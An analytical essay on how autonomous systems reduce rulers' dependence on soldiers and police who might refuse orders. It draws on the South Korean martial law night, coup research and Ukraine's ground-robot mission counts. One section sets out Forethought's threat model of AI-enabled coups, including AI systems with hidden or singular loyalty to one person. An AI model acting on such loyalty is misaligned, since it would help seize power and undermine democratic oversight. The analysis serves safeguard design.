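# The Share of Military and Police Work Done by Autonomous Systems

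## Why rulers need soldiers and police, and how to measure their replacement

Armies and police forces have always consisted mainly of people, but machines now do part of their work. Drones scout and strike, uncrewed ground vehicles haul supplies to the front line in Ukraine, software identifies possible targets for officers, and some police departments send a drone to an emergency call ahead of a patrol car. Many of these machines are remotely operated, meaning that a person steers or fires them from a distance. Others are autonomous, meaning that once started, they drive, search or attack without a person directing each step. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

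Public debate about autonomous military and police systems mostly concerns accuracy, civilian deaths and the laws of war. These systems also raise an older political question about how much rulers depend on people to carry out their orders. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd or shut a parliament has to find people who will do it, and those people sometimes refuse. Machines might reduce the number of people the ruler needs, but they don't always do so, since a drone with a pilot, a navigator and a mechanic still needs three people.

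### Force and obedience

La Boétie, in *The Politics of Obedience*, a French essay of the sixteenth century, argued that subjects keep themselves in servitude by obeying, and that a tyrant falls once they stop, even if nobody attacks him. Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume made a narrower and more useful version of this argument in his essay "Of the First Principles of Government". He wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like beasts, but he still had to lead his mamluks (slave soldiers) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion".

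In La Boétie's version, the ruler has to persuade nearly everyone, while in Hume's he can ignore most of the population as long as the armed few stay willing. Machines might end the second kind of dependence, since a machine could do a guard's job.

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) asked why the century had been full of revolutions when theorists had been saying since its start that better state weapons made them less likely. She answered that governments had always outgunned their subjects so heavily that improved weapons changed very little. The willingness of soldiers and police to use their weapons, however, varied from one crisis to the next. When they refused, the arms changed hands, as happened within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. Her milder example was the French crisis of 1968, when President de Gaulle left Paris to see General Massu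 and other commanders and won the army's support by offering concessions. Arendt remarked that he would not have needed to make the trip if commands had been enough.

Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let "one man with a pushbutton" destroy whomever he pleased. In 1969 she also cited a forecast that such robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. That forecast failed, which is a good reason to check similar claims against counts of actual soldiers.

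A ruler with a pushbutton would still need people to build the robots and keep them running. Roger Berkowitz raised this objection in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay that reads Arendt in light of American drone strikes. He granted that no tyrant is fully self-sufficient, but argued that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can justify arresting and killing dissenters. Berkowitz gave no examples, and the claim is speculation about psychology, though plausible. Timing also gives it some support, because a soldier who refuses to fire prevents the shot, while a mechanic who quits today doesn't disable the drone he serviced yesterday. The ruler still needs mechanics over a period of months, so their cooperation matters more to a regime that has to last than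 to a plot that has to succeed overnight.

### The argument applied to AI

In April 2025, the research institute Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the modern version of this argument. Like Hume, they start from the fact that even dictators rely on others: soldiers for force, civil servants for administration, and a workforce for production. Any of these people can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a check on power throughout history. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs, including the soldiers' jobs, by controlling robots and drones. A leader has to earn and keep a soldier's allegiance, but a designer could make an AI system "singularly loyal" to one person, who could then stage a coup without any human supporters.

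The argument depends most on the step about loyalty, which Forethought does not treat as automatic. Davidson and his colleagues expect pressure to make military AI follow the law, and close scrutiny of whether it does, but they worry that the pressure may fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a plausible reason to ask that the machines obey him. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, and generals may not want a weapon that decides such matters itself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robots and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first.

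Competition makes this worse. Armies are cautious about handing weapons to software, but a rival's progress makes caution risky, and Forethought expects war or the threat of it to lead to hurried deployment with weak safeguards. With an enemy at the border, the objection that the robots might one day serve a coup would sound speculative. This forecast is reasonable, but it is based on incentives and doesn't show how far the process has gone.

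A plotter would not have to automate the whole army, either. Coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the other units from intervening. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained this with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers dread fighting their own side and want to end up with the winner, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. Suppose a tenth of the army storms the key buildings, silences the senior commanders and announces on the radio that the military supports the new government. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they do not know that their comrades feel the same, finding out is dangerous, and every hour without resistance makes the announcement more believable.

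The same reasoning applies to machines. Davidson thinks that if a tenth of an automated force were secretly loyal to a plotter, that would be enough for the plot to succeed, provided the rest did nothing whenever legal authority was in doubt. So a rule that robots should do nothing in a crisis could help the plotter, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

Even if a plotter needs only a small minority of soldiers to take a country, that minority has been easy to recruit in some places and hard in others. Automation could therefore remove a substantial obstacle to coups where recruiting is hard. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, hardly any of them in mature democracies. According to Davidson, US military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be too, so a plotter has no one to approach first. Robots that replaced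 these personnel would have whatever loyalties their designers and buyers chose.

Rulers also need people's cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was widespread and the country could not function without the people who had stopped cooperating. Advanced AI might replace those people as well, but that would involve the whole economy, well beyond soldiers and police.

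Forethought says its analysis concerns AI far more capable than that of 2025, able to surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and to run robots that can fully replace a soldier. Davidson and his colleagues noted broad disagreement about when such systems would arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders found five or ten years plausible. They describe four military routes to a coup. Three of them (a command structure that favours one person, hidden loyalties, and hacking) assume that the armed forces have already deployed autonomous systems widely. The fourth, in which someone secretly builds a private robot army, does not. Most of the danger therefore depends a good deal on how much military work machines already do, and on what terms.

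### Approving and vetoing

The United States has the most detailed official vocabulary for those terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the categories to a popular image of a decision loop. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop" and engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes a missile that finds its own way to a target a person has picked. With a human "on the loop", the weapon chooses its targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets on its own. A remotely operated gun that a person aims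 and fires is less autonomous than any of these.

The first two arrangements, often lumped together as "human control", are close to opposites for an operator with a shameful order. If every strike needs her approval, she can prevent one by doing nothing. She can stall, complain about the picture, or ask for the order in writing. If she has only a veto, the strike goes ahead unless she notices the problem and intervenes in time, which is an open act of disobedience. Soldiers who balk at an order often do so quietly, as some did in South Korea in December 2024, and a veto leaves little room for that.

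American policy does not require human approval. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of each shot. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026 would partly define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. These powers would give operators a veto, but the association's account of the draft includes no requirement that a person approve each target.

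### Four measures

It helps to keep four quantities apart:

- The task share is the fraction of a given kind of task that machines do instead of people on the spot.
- The decision share is the fraction of actions that no person chooses or approves individually.
- The staffing ratio is the number of people, support staff included, that a given amount of work or force requires.
- The compliance threshold is the smallest number of people who must obey for an order to take effect.

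Task share, headcount and decision share can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Sixty carriers each make one supply delivery a day to a front line. The army then buys remotely operated ground robots, which take over 48 of the 60 daily deliveries. Eight crews of four people operate the robots, eight mechanics repair them, and 12 carriers go on as before. The task share is now 80%, but headcount has fallen only from 60 to 52, and the decision share is zero because a person steers every robot.

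In the same invented example, suppose new software lets the robots drive themselves, so that one dispatcher can send out all 48. The mechanics and the 12 carriers stay, so the staff is now 21 people. The task share stays the same. The decision share is zero if the dispatcher approves each run, and 80% if she only starts the software each morning and it picks the runs.

The compliance threshold can only be calculated for a particular order. Suppose a mutinous general needs 30 deliveries in one day to supply his march on the capital. With carriers alone, 30 people must agree to go. With the steered robots, each crew makes six runs a day, so he needs five full crews, or 20 people, provided the robots start the day in working order. With the dispatcher, he needs only one person to agree.

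| | Carriers only | Robots with crews | Robots with one dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Decision share | 0% | 0% | 0% or 80% |
| People employed | 60 | 52 | 21 |
| Staffing ratio (people per daily delivery) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Compliance threshold (30 deliveries in one day) | 30 | 20 | 1 |

Only the compliance threshold bears directly on seizures of power, because it alone counts the people whose refusal would stop the plot. Machines can do a high share of the tasks and still need a large crew, any of whom may refuse. The decision share can mislead in both directions. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles are of little use for seizing power, but they may choose every target themselves, since no person is fast enough. The Pentagon's directive exempts many such defensive systems from its special senior review so long as an operator supervises them.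 Arendt's man with the pushbutton picks every victim himself, so the machines' decision share is zero, yet he is the worst case in the literature. Requiring a human to make the decisions doesn't protect anyone when that human is the tyrant.

The staffing ratio comes closer and is often the best available clue, but it counts people whose refusal would take effect too late. The general's eight mechanics, for example, are on the payroll, but he can do without their consent for one day. The ratio also leaves out people who only have to stand aside, and if Singh is right, most coups depend on them.

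The threshold, like the decision share, can change while the machines stay the same. Forethought suggests putting small groups of autonomous weapons under separate junior officers, so that a general could command many of them only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons might accept an order only after several people had approved it, perhaps with a court able to block it. If the invented dispatcher needed four colleagues to countersign each day's runs, the threshold would rise from one to five, even though the robots would carry the same loads.

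### Why there is no overall figure

No government publishes the share of its military and police work that machines do. One obstacle to measuring it is the lack of a shared definition. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, and American usage is also inconsistent. The Service distinguishes such weapons from those that a human supervises and can halt, but the Pentagon's directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. Two people counting the autonomous weapons in the same arsenal could therefore reach different totals.

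The directive also leaves out much of what a count of military labour would need. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as supply robots and unarmed surveillance drones, however autonomous they are. It binds the Department of Defense and does not cover city police.

Counting hardware would not measure the decision share. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field. A change of orders could let a weapon that had been waiting for approval choose its own targets. Measuring the decision share would therefore require records of each engagement. The Senate committee's draft would require systems to record how they selected their targets, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. Such records could in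 principle supply the numerator, if Congress enacted the requirement and the Pentagon released the results.

Secrecy makes public release of the data doubtful. Senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, but these reports go to the congressional defence committees.

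Even if every government opened its files, there would be no common unit for adding a supply run to an air strike, or an hour of border watch to an arrest, so any weighting would be arbitrary. A task share makes sense for one kind of task in one force over a stated period. Even then, the choice of unit matters, because robots that make most of the supply trips may carry much less than half the weight.

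## South Korea, December 2024: soldiers who held back

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, of anti-state activities and of conspiring with North Korea. The soldiers he sent to the Assembly did not stop its members from voting to end martial law, and he lifted it six hours after declaring it. Nobody died. His plan depended on generals, colonels, pilots, police officers and spies. Many of them have since testified, so the case shows in rare detail where an order can fail as it passes down the chain of command.

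### The night

South Korea's constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon had to stop 151 members from voting to lift it. He had just made Park An-su, the army chief of staff, martial law commander, and Park issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the Assembly's gates at about 23:00. Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, an English version of the April 2025 judgment that removed Yoon from office, records that he phoned the national police commissioner six times and that the commissioner ordered a complete blockade. Some lawmakers climbed the fences to get in, but others never got inside.

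The defence ministry counted about 1,580 soldiers who took part across all sites. Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th* lists the units. The 707th Special Mission Group, the 1st Airborne Special Forces Brigade and a military police unit of the Capital Defense Command went to the Assembly. Another airborne brigade and counterintelligence investigators went to the National Election Commission and other places. Yoon wanted the commission's computers searched for evidence of electoral fraud.

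Soldiers broke windows and entered the Assembly's main building at 00:36. Aides had piled furniture against the chamber doors, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Between 00:40 and 00:50, Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, ordered commanders to break into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out. The session opened at 00:48. At 01:02 all 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. The troops began to leave nine minutes later, but Yoon did not announce that he accepted the vote until 04:26.

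### Who refused and who stalled

Few people refused outright. Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to help the Defense Counterintelligence Command arrest politicians. The command's chief, Yeo In-hyung, then gave him a list of names. Hong declined, and Yoon fired him. The police commissioner, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he had ignored a similar request to track politicians' whereabouts because it was illegal, though his officers were blocking the Assembly's gates at the time.

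The best-known case is that of Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command and sent his troops to the Assembly as ordered. By his own account, he decided that the order to drag lawmakers out was clearly illegal, told his men not to enter the chamber and kept live ammunition from individual soldiers. At the Capital Defense Command, Lee Jin-woo passed the same order to Colonel Cho Sung-hyun. Cho testified that he asked Lee to reconsider and told the units still on their way to wait before crossing the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly's district.

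Some of the delay came from officers following an ordinary rule rather than their conscience. From 22:48 the special forces asked repeatedly for permission to fly helicopters through restricted airspace over Seoul, and officers at the Capital Defense Command refused because they did not know the purpose of the flights. Permission came at 23:31, 43 minutes after the first request. The refusals probably delayed Yoon more than most of the deliberate stalling did.

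Other troops dawdled. Counterintelligence soldiers heading to an election commission training centre slowed down and pulled in at rest stops. According to a lawmaker's report, some who had judged the order illegal went to a convenience store to eat instant noodles, and a brigadier general assaulted a major who questioned the deployment. Special forces soldiers later told reporters that their superiors had not told them what was happening, in most cases not even where they were going, and many said they had deliberately carried out orders slowly.

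### What the courts found

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously. The judge Eungi Hong recounts in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court heard 16 witnesses, including the defence minister and the police commissioner. The court rejected Yoon's argument that he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties by military and police forces".

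In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty (Cyprus Mail, *S Korea's ex-president Yoon jailed for life over insurrection*, 2026). The judges' reasons for the lighter sentence were that the planning did not look meticulous, the defendants had tried to limit physical force, and there was hardly any violence (한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*).

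Another panel of the same court sentenced five commanders on 21 September 2026. According to 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, Yeo received 18 years, Lee 15, the military intelligence commander Moon Sang-ho 12, Park ten and Kwak nine. The judges gave Lee some credit for sending his men unarmed, and Park for forbidding tasers and blank rounds. But they found that Lee's troops did not use force because field commanders and soldiers were passive and citizens resisted, and held that this did not excuse him. Kwak, the officer most often praised for refusing orders, was sentenced largely for those he carried out. The judges found that he had played the leading role in the attempt to block the vote, and reduced his sentence because he had confessed early and testified consistently. Kim Hyun-tae, who led the 707th group on the ground, had already received 12 years, according to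 Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026).

The February and September panels explained the lack of violence differently. If Yoon's side wanted little force, as the February panel thought, the soldiers' reluctance prevented less violence. In his final statement on appeal, Yoon denied ordering any violence at all. But the September panel found that he had told Lee to have lawmakers carried out of the chamber one by one, and the Constitutional Court made a similar finding about his order to the special forces. Yoon's side could have wanted to avoid shooting and still have ordered lawmakers removed by hand, and that order failed because the people who received it did not carry it out.

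Much of this could still change. The appeal ruling in Yoon's insurrection case is due on 26 January 2027. In November 2026 the Supreme Court sent part of former prime minister Han Duck-soo's case back for retrial, ruling that prosecutors must strictly prove intent to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. That standard may help officers who say they did not understand what they were part of.

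One part of the plot did use uncrewed machines, though a general still had to agree to send them. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years for ordering drone flights into North Korea, which he hoped would provoke an attack and give him a pretext for martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) adds that the head of the Drone Operations Command received a suspended sentence.

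### How much the soldiers' reluctance mattered

Other people also did much to defeat Yoon. A valid vote required 151 lawmakers in the chamber, however gentle the soldiers were. Citizens helped lawmakers over the fences, and aides blocked the doors. The planning was also poor. Officers had told troops to expect trouble with North Korea, nobody had cleared the helicopter flights in advance, and the order to empty the chamber came when the session was about to open or already under way. Television and the internet kept working, so the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, could broadcast his climb over the fence to tens of thousands of viewers.

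But willing troops could have overcome most of this. About 300 soldiers had entered the building by 00:45, some of them from units that train to storm defended rooms, and they faced office workers with furniture and fire extinguishers. At most 22 minutes passed between the order to clear the chamber and the vote, so the soldiers' reluctance only had to last that long. If the plotters had planned better and given the order at 23:30, the soldiers would have had to hold out for much longer, and no one knows whether they would have.

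The vote at 01:02 also gave officers who stalled a decision of parliament to cite. Until then, they had been defying the president on their own reading of the law. According to prosecutors, Yoon told Lee Jin-woo to carry on despite the vote, saying he could declare martial law a second or third time, but the troops left.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the case as evidence for the institute's wider argument, claiming that commanders who refused orders "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". That seems right, though "refused" overstates their resistance. The main commanders obeyed the order to deploy, and some balked at the next order.

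### Which refusals would machines remove?

Each step of the plan needed somebody's cooperation. The table describes how each step might have gone with machines in place of the people who carried it out.

| Step | What people did | If machines did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the flights | Officers withheld permission for 43 minutes | The delay goes if software accepts the president's authority without asking for a reason |
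| Deploying the force | The main commanders complied | Commanders can still refuse, unless the president can activate the machines directly |
| Blocking the gates | Police obeyed, but many lawmakers got past them | No officer is left to hesitate at the fence |
| Locating politicians | An intelligence official refused, and the police chief says he ignored the request | Both refusals go if software can track phones without an operator's approval |
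| Emptying the chamber | Kwak and Cho held their men back, and soldiers moved slowly | The soldiers' reluctance goes; the commanders' goes only if orders bypass them |
| Searching the election commission | Some troops dawdled on the road | The dawdling goes, and a remote search might need no journey at all |

Locating politicians would be the easiest step to automate, because it requires data rather than physical force. Emptying the chamber would be the hardest, because a robot would have to push through a barricade and carry struggling legislators outside without killing them, which is much more delicate than firing a weapon. Armed drones could have threatened or killed the lawmakers, but a president who wanted to call the result lawful had reasons to avoid a massacre.

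Automation would first remove refusals by the lower ranks. The September judges credited restraint to soldiers and field commanders, while the generals above them had mostly passed the orders on. An automated force that kept the same generals would therefore have kept the people less likely to refuse orders.

### Defections in the wider record

One night in Seoul proves little about other countries. The largest body of evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each of which aimed to remove a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it fully achieved its stated goal and had a discernible effect on the outcome. 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

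Part of their explanation is that a peaceful movement can draw in large numbers of ordinary people, including relatives and neighbours of soldiers and police, and doesn't threaten the lives of those who change sides. In their statistical models, campaigns that caused defections in the security forces were several times as likely to succeed as campaigns that did not. In one of their cases, the Philippines in 1986, large crowds gathered around mutinous troops in Manila, and soldiers President Marcos sent against them refused to attack.

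These figures show a correlation, and causation probably runs both ways. Soldiers desert a government they expect to fall, so some defections result from a movement's approaching success. The data also favour campaigns large enough for historians to notice, and may miss movements that loyal troops crushed in the first week. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones. If soldiers' consciences reliably restrained governments, the rate should not have dropped so far, though Chenoweth attributed much of the decline to smaller crowds and weaker organisation.

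Yoon's martial law lasted hours, so it falls outside this kind of data. Research on coups fits it better. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh examined coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. He described a coup as a coordination game in which each officer tries to join the side he expects the others to join, an idea Davidson borrowed. Singh rejected two common views, that a coup is a battle the stronger side wins and that it is a kind of election in which officers back the side they prefer.

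This explains why rank matters so much in Singh's data. Generals can make others expect them to win by calling meetings and giving orders through normal channels, and their attempts usually succeeded. Plotters from lower ranks lack those channels and usually failed.

Yoon began with nearly everything Singh's account recommends. He was the lawful commander in chief and had the support of his defence minister, who opened the night by threatening, in a video conference, to punish disobedient commanders. But Yoon didn't control what everybody could see. Officers with phones could watch lawmakers arriving, colleagues hesitating and, at 01:02, the vote. Each hesitation made the next one safer. Robots would contribute nothing to this process, because they wouldn't hesitate when others stopped, and they would have no doubts that could encourage human officers.

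### Beijing and Leipzig, 1989

In May 1989 the Chinese leadership ordered the army into Beijing to end the student protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, objected to acting on a spoken order, refused to lead his men in, and went into hospital. The authorities later court-martialled and imprisoned him. Andrew Jacobs and Chris Buckley reconstructed the episode in "Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light" (*The New York Times*, 2014). Crowds stopped the first columns on the outskirts of the city, and the troops pulled back.

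The leadership still spent the next two weeks assembling more soldiers from several parts of the country, and on the night of 3 June those soldiers shot their way to the square. Soldiers from Xu's own army, the 38th, were among those who fired on the crowds, under other officers. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig, where police, soldiers and factory militias stood ready to stop them. According to Mary Elise Sarotte's *The Collapse* (2014), the acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, phoned Berlin for instructions and reached Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, who promised to call back. Krenz did not call in time. The crowd was far larger than anyone had planned for, and the local authorities told their forces to act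 only in self-defence. Krenz called to approve after the march had passed.

Xu's refusal was far more direct than anything that happened in Leipzig, yet it achieved less. Deng Xiaoping wanted the square cleared, and he had enough time and armies to replace one general. In Leipzig, the divided leadership had a single evening to act, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The men there didn't have to disobey anyone, because no one in Berlin would take responsibility for ordering them to attack. A machine that waited for a fresh order would also have held back in Leipzig, but one with standing instructions to break up illegal marches would have acted while Krenz was still deciding.

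### How strong is the brake?

One objection is that most people obey orders. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a study of a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men in occupied Poland. In July 1942 its commander, visibly upset, told his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly of the village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. More dropped out once the killing began, but Browning estimated that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot kept shooting, although they could have refused at almost no risk.

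A ruler can also choose who receives the order. James Quinlivan's "Coup-proofing" (1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built parallel armed forces, filled sensitive posts through ties of family, sect or tribe, and set several security agencies to watch each other. Outsiders, including mercenaries, can serve the same purpose. Bahrain has long recruited Sunni foreigners into the police and army that control its Shia majority, and in March 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more than a thousand soldiers and police officers to support the monarchy during mass protests.

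Even without foreigners, a leader can replace doubtful officers before he needs them. Yoon moved a defence minister who had opposed talk of martial law to another job, and gave the post to Kim Yong-hyun three months before the attempt. In the United States, Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, lists the many generals and admirals President Trump removed in the first months of his second term, and concludes that displeasing him can now end any military career. She also argues that the military is no longer the main means of coercion, since computer networks, artificial intelligence, disinformation and financial manipulation can threaten democracy too. That would make soldiers' refusal to act even less important. But Yoon had a modern state at his disposal, and he still sent soldiers by helicopter when he needed to stop a vote that night.

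A leader's own guards can also hold back. On 3 January 2025, about 200 men from the Presidential Security Service and attached troops prevented investigators from arresting Yoon at his residence. When the investigators returned on 15 January with far more police, most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators took Yoon into custody.

A little doubt among officers is more likely to stop an order when all of them must obey than when any one of them would be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that an order has to pass through five officers in turn, and each obeys with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all five obey is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the order fails about four times in ten even though each officer is likely to obey. If a ruler instead needs only one of three units, and each would refuse with an independent probability of 10%, all three refuse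 only one time in a thousand. Seoul that night was closer to the first case, and Beijing to the second. Real officers watch each other, so their refusals cluster, which makes both total obedience and total refusal more likely than these figures imply.

Defenders of the brake reply that it works mostly by deterring leaders from giving the order at all. A leader who believes that his troops may refuse must consider the risk of humiliating failure, prison or worse, and may decide not to try. In June 1987 Chun Doo-hwan, then South Korea's military ruler, prepared to send soldiers against huge protests but called them off, and his government soon conceded direct presidential elections. Historians also point to American pressure and the approaching Seoul Olympics, so doubts about the army's reliability were at most one reason among several. Evidence of deterrence is nearly always this uncertain,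 because researchers can't count the coups that leaders decided not to attempt.

At his confirmation hearing in September 2024, lawmakers asked Kim Yong-hyun, Yoon's nominee for defence minister, whether he would support martial law. He dismissed the idea as out of date and asked, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?" Three months later he and Yoon gave the order. Doubt about the army's obedience had not deterred them, but it may have led them to tell the troops so little. That secrecy added to the confusion that helped defeat them.

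A ruler who depends on people can't easily remove this kind of uncertainty, because asking a battalion whether it would storm parliament would reveal his plan. He could test software in simulation as often as he liked, although the engineers who ran the tests would then know the plan.

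## Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army is short of infantry and holds a front of about 1,200 kilometres, where drones attack almost anything that moves. It has given ground robots a growing share of the infantry's work. The country's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of the missions these robots complete, though the count covers only some kinds of work. Few armies have released anything comparable.

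Most of that work is carrying loads over the last few kilometres to the front. Trucks can bring ammunition, water, food and batteries to distribution points in the rear, but the positions that need them are small and scattered. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how loads pass from trucks to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian reconnaissance a pattern to spot. Wounded soldiers make the same journey in reverse, and some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Robots work mainly on this stretch, beyond the point where commanders will risk a vehicle with a driver.

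### The monthly count

The series for 2026 appears in *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), a report by the state news agency Ukrinform on the ministry's November release.

| Month (2026) | Logistics and evacuation missions | Change on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
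| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |

The revisions are small. An earlier release, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), put August at 25,143 missions, seven more than the revised figure. October's total is an average of one mission every 85 seconds over the month.

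October's count was 4.18 times January's, which is equivalent to doubling every 4.4 months (log₂ 4.18 ≈ 2.06 doublings in nine months). The count doubled about every four months from January to August, then slowed from August to October to a rate that would double it in a little over six months.

Recent growth may not be exponential, though two months of figures are too few to tell. The count rose by 3,355 in September and 2,907 in October. If it kept rising by about 3,000 a month, the next doubling would take more than ten months. Growth has to slow eventually, because a unit whose robots already make four in five of its deliveries can increase robot deliveries by only a quarter unless it starts moving more supplies.

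Much of the early growth came from new users. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), 67 units were using ground robots in November 2025, when they carried out about 2,900 missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) reports a rise from 117 units to 230 as monthly missions grew from January to May. Dividing missions by units gives about 64 per unit in January and 61 in May. The average unit was therefore no busier in May than in January, and the total nearly doubled because the number of units did. (A "unit" here may be a company or a whole brigade, so the averages are rough.)

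### What DELTA records and what it leaves out

The counts come from DELTA, the digital system Ukrainian forces use to follow the battlefield and plan operations. A unit enters a planned supply or evacuation mission, and after the robot completes it, specialists at Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, verify the result. DELTA then produces a report and calculates the unit's points. The unit can spend them on Brave1's online market, which offers drones, electronic warfare equipment and ground robots.

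The points give units a strong reason to report everything they do, so some of the rise between November 2025 and January 2026, when the count more than doubled, may reflect better reporting. Units might also split one load into two trips to earn more points, depending on how the scheme awards them. Verification wouldn't catch unnecessary missions, though it should catch invented ones.

The total omits some of what robots do and most of the data needed to calculate their share of tasks. Since the summer, the ministry's releases have covered only logistics and evacuation, not assaults or minelaying, although in March the ministry described the same series as "combat and logistical" missions. The count also includes only completed missions, so it omits failures. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to rescue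 him before a seventh brought him back after a journey of 64 kilometres. The count would presumably include only the seventh robot's mission.

The figures also omit the weight carried and the distance travelled. A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). If every October mission had carried that much, the total would have been 6,300 to 9,400 tonnes. The true figure is probably lower, since some missions carried a single wounded soldier.

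The most serious gap is that the ministry does not publish how many deliveries people, trucks and aerial drones make. Without that number, nobody can say what share of the army's frontline supply goes by robot. Until recently the army may not have had the number either. In December 2026 DELTA gained a module called Order Desk, which tracks each supply request from approval to confirmed delivery. Укрінформ's *У системі DELTA запустили модуль для координації військової логістики* (2026) quotes the ministry as explaining that such requests often go through messaging apps and phone calls, so staff have to piece together what happened from different chats. If units use the module for all their deliveries, the ministry could eventually calculate a national task share.

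### Shares in particular units

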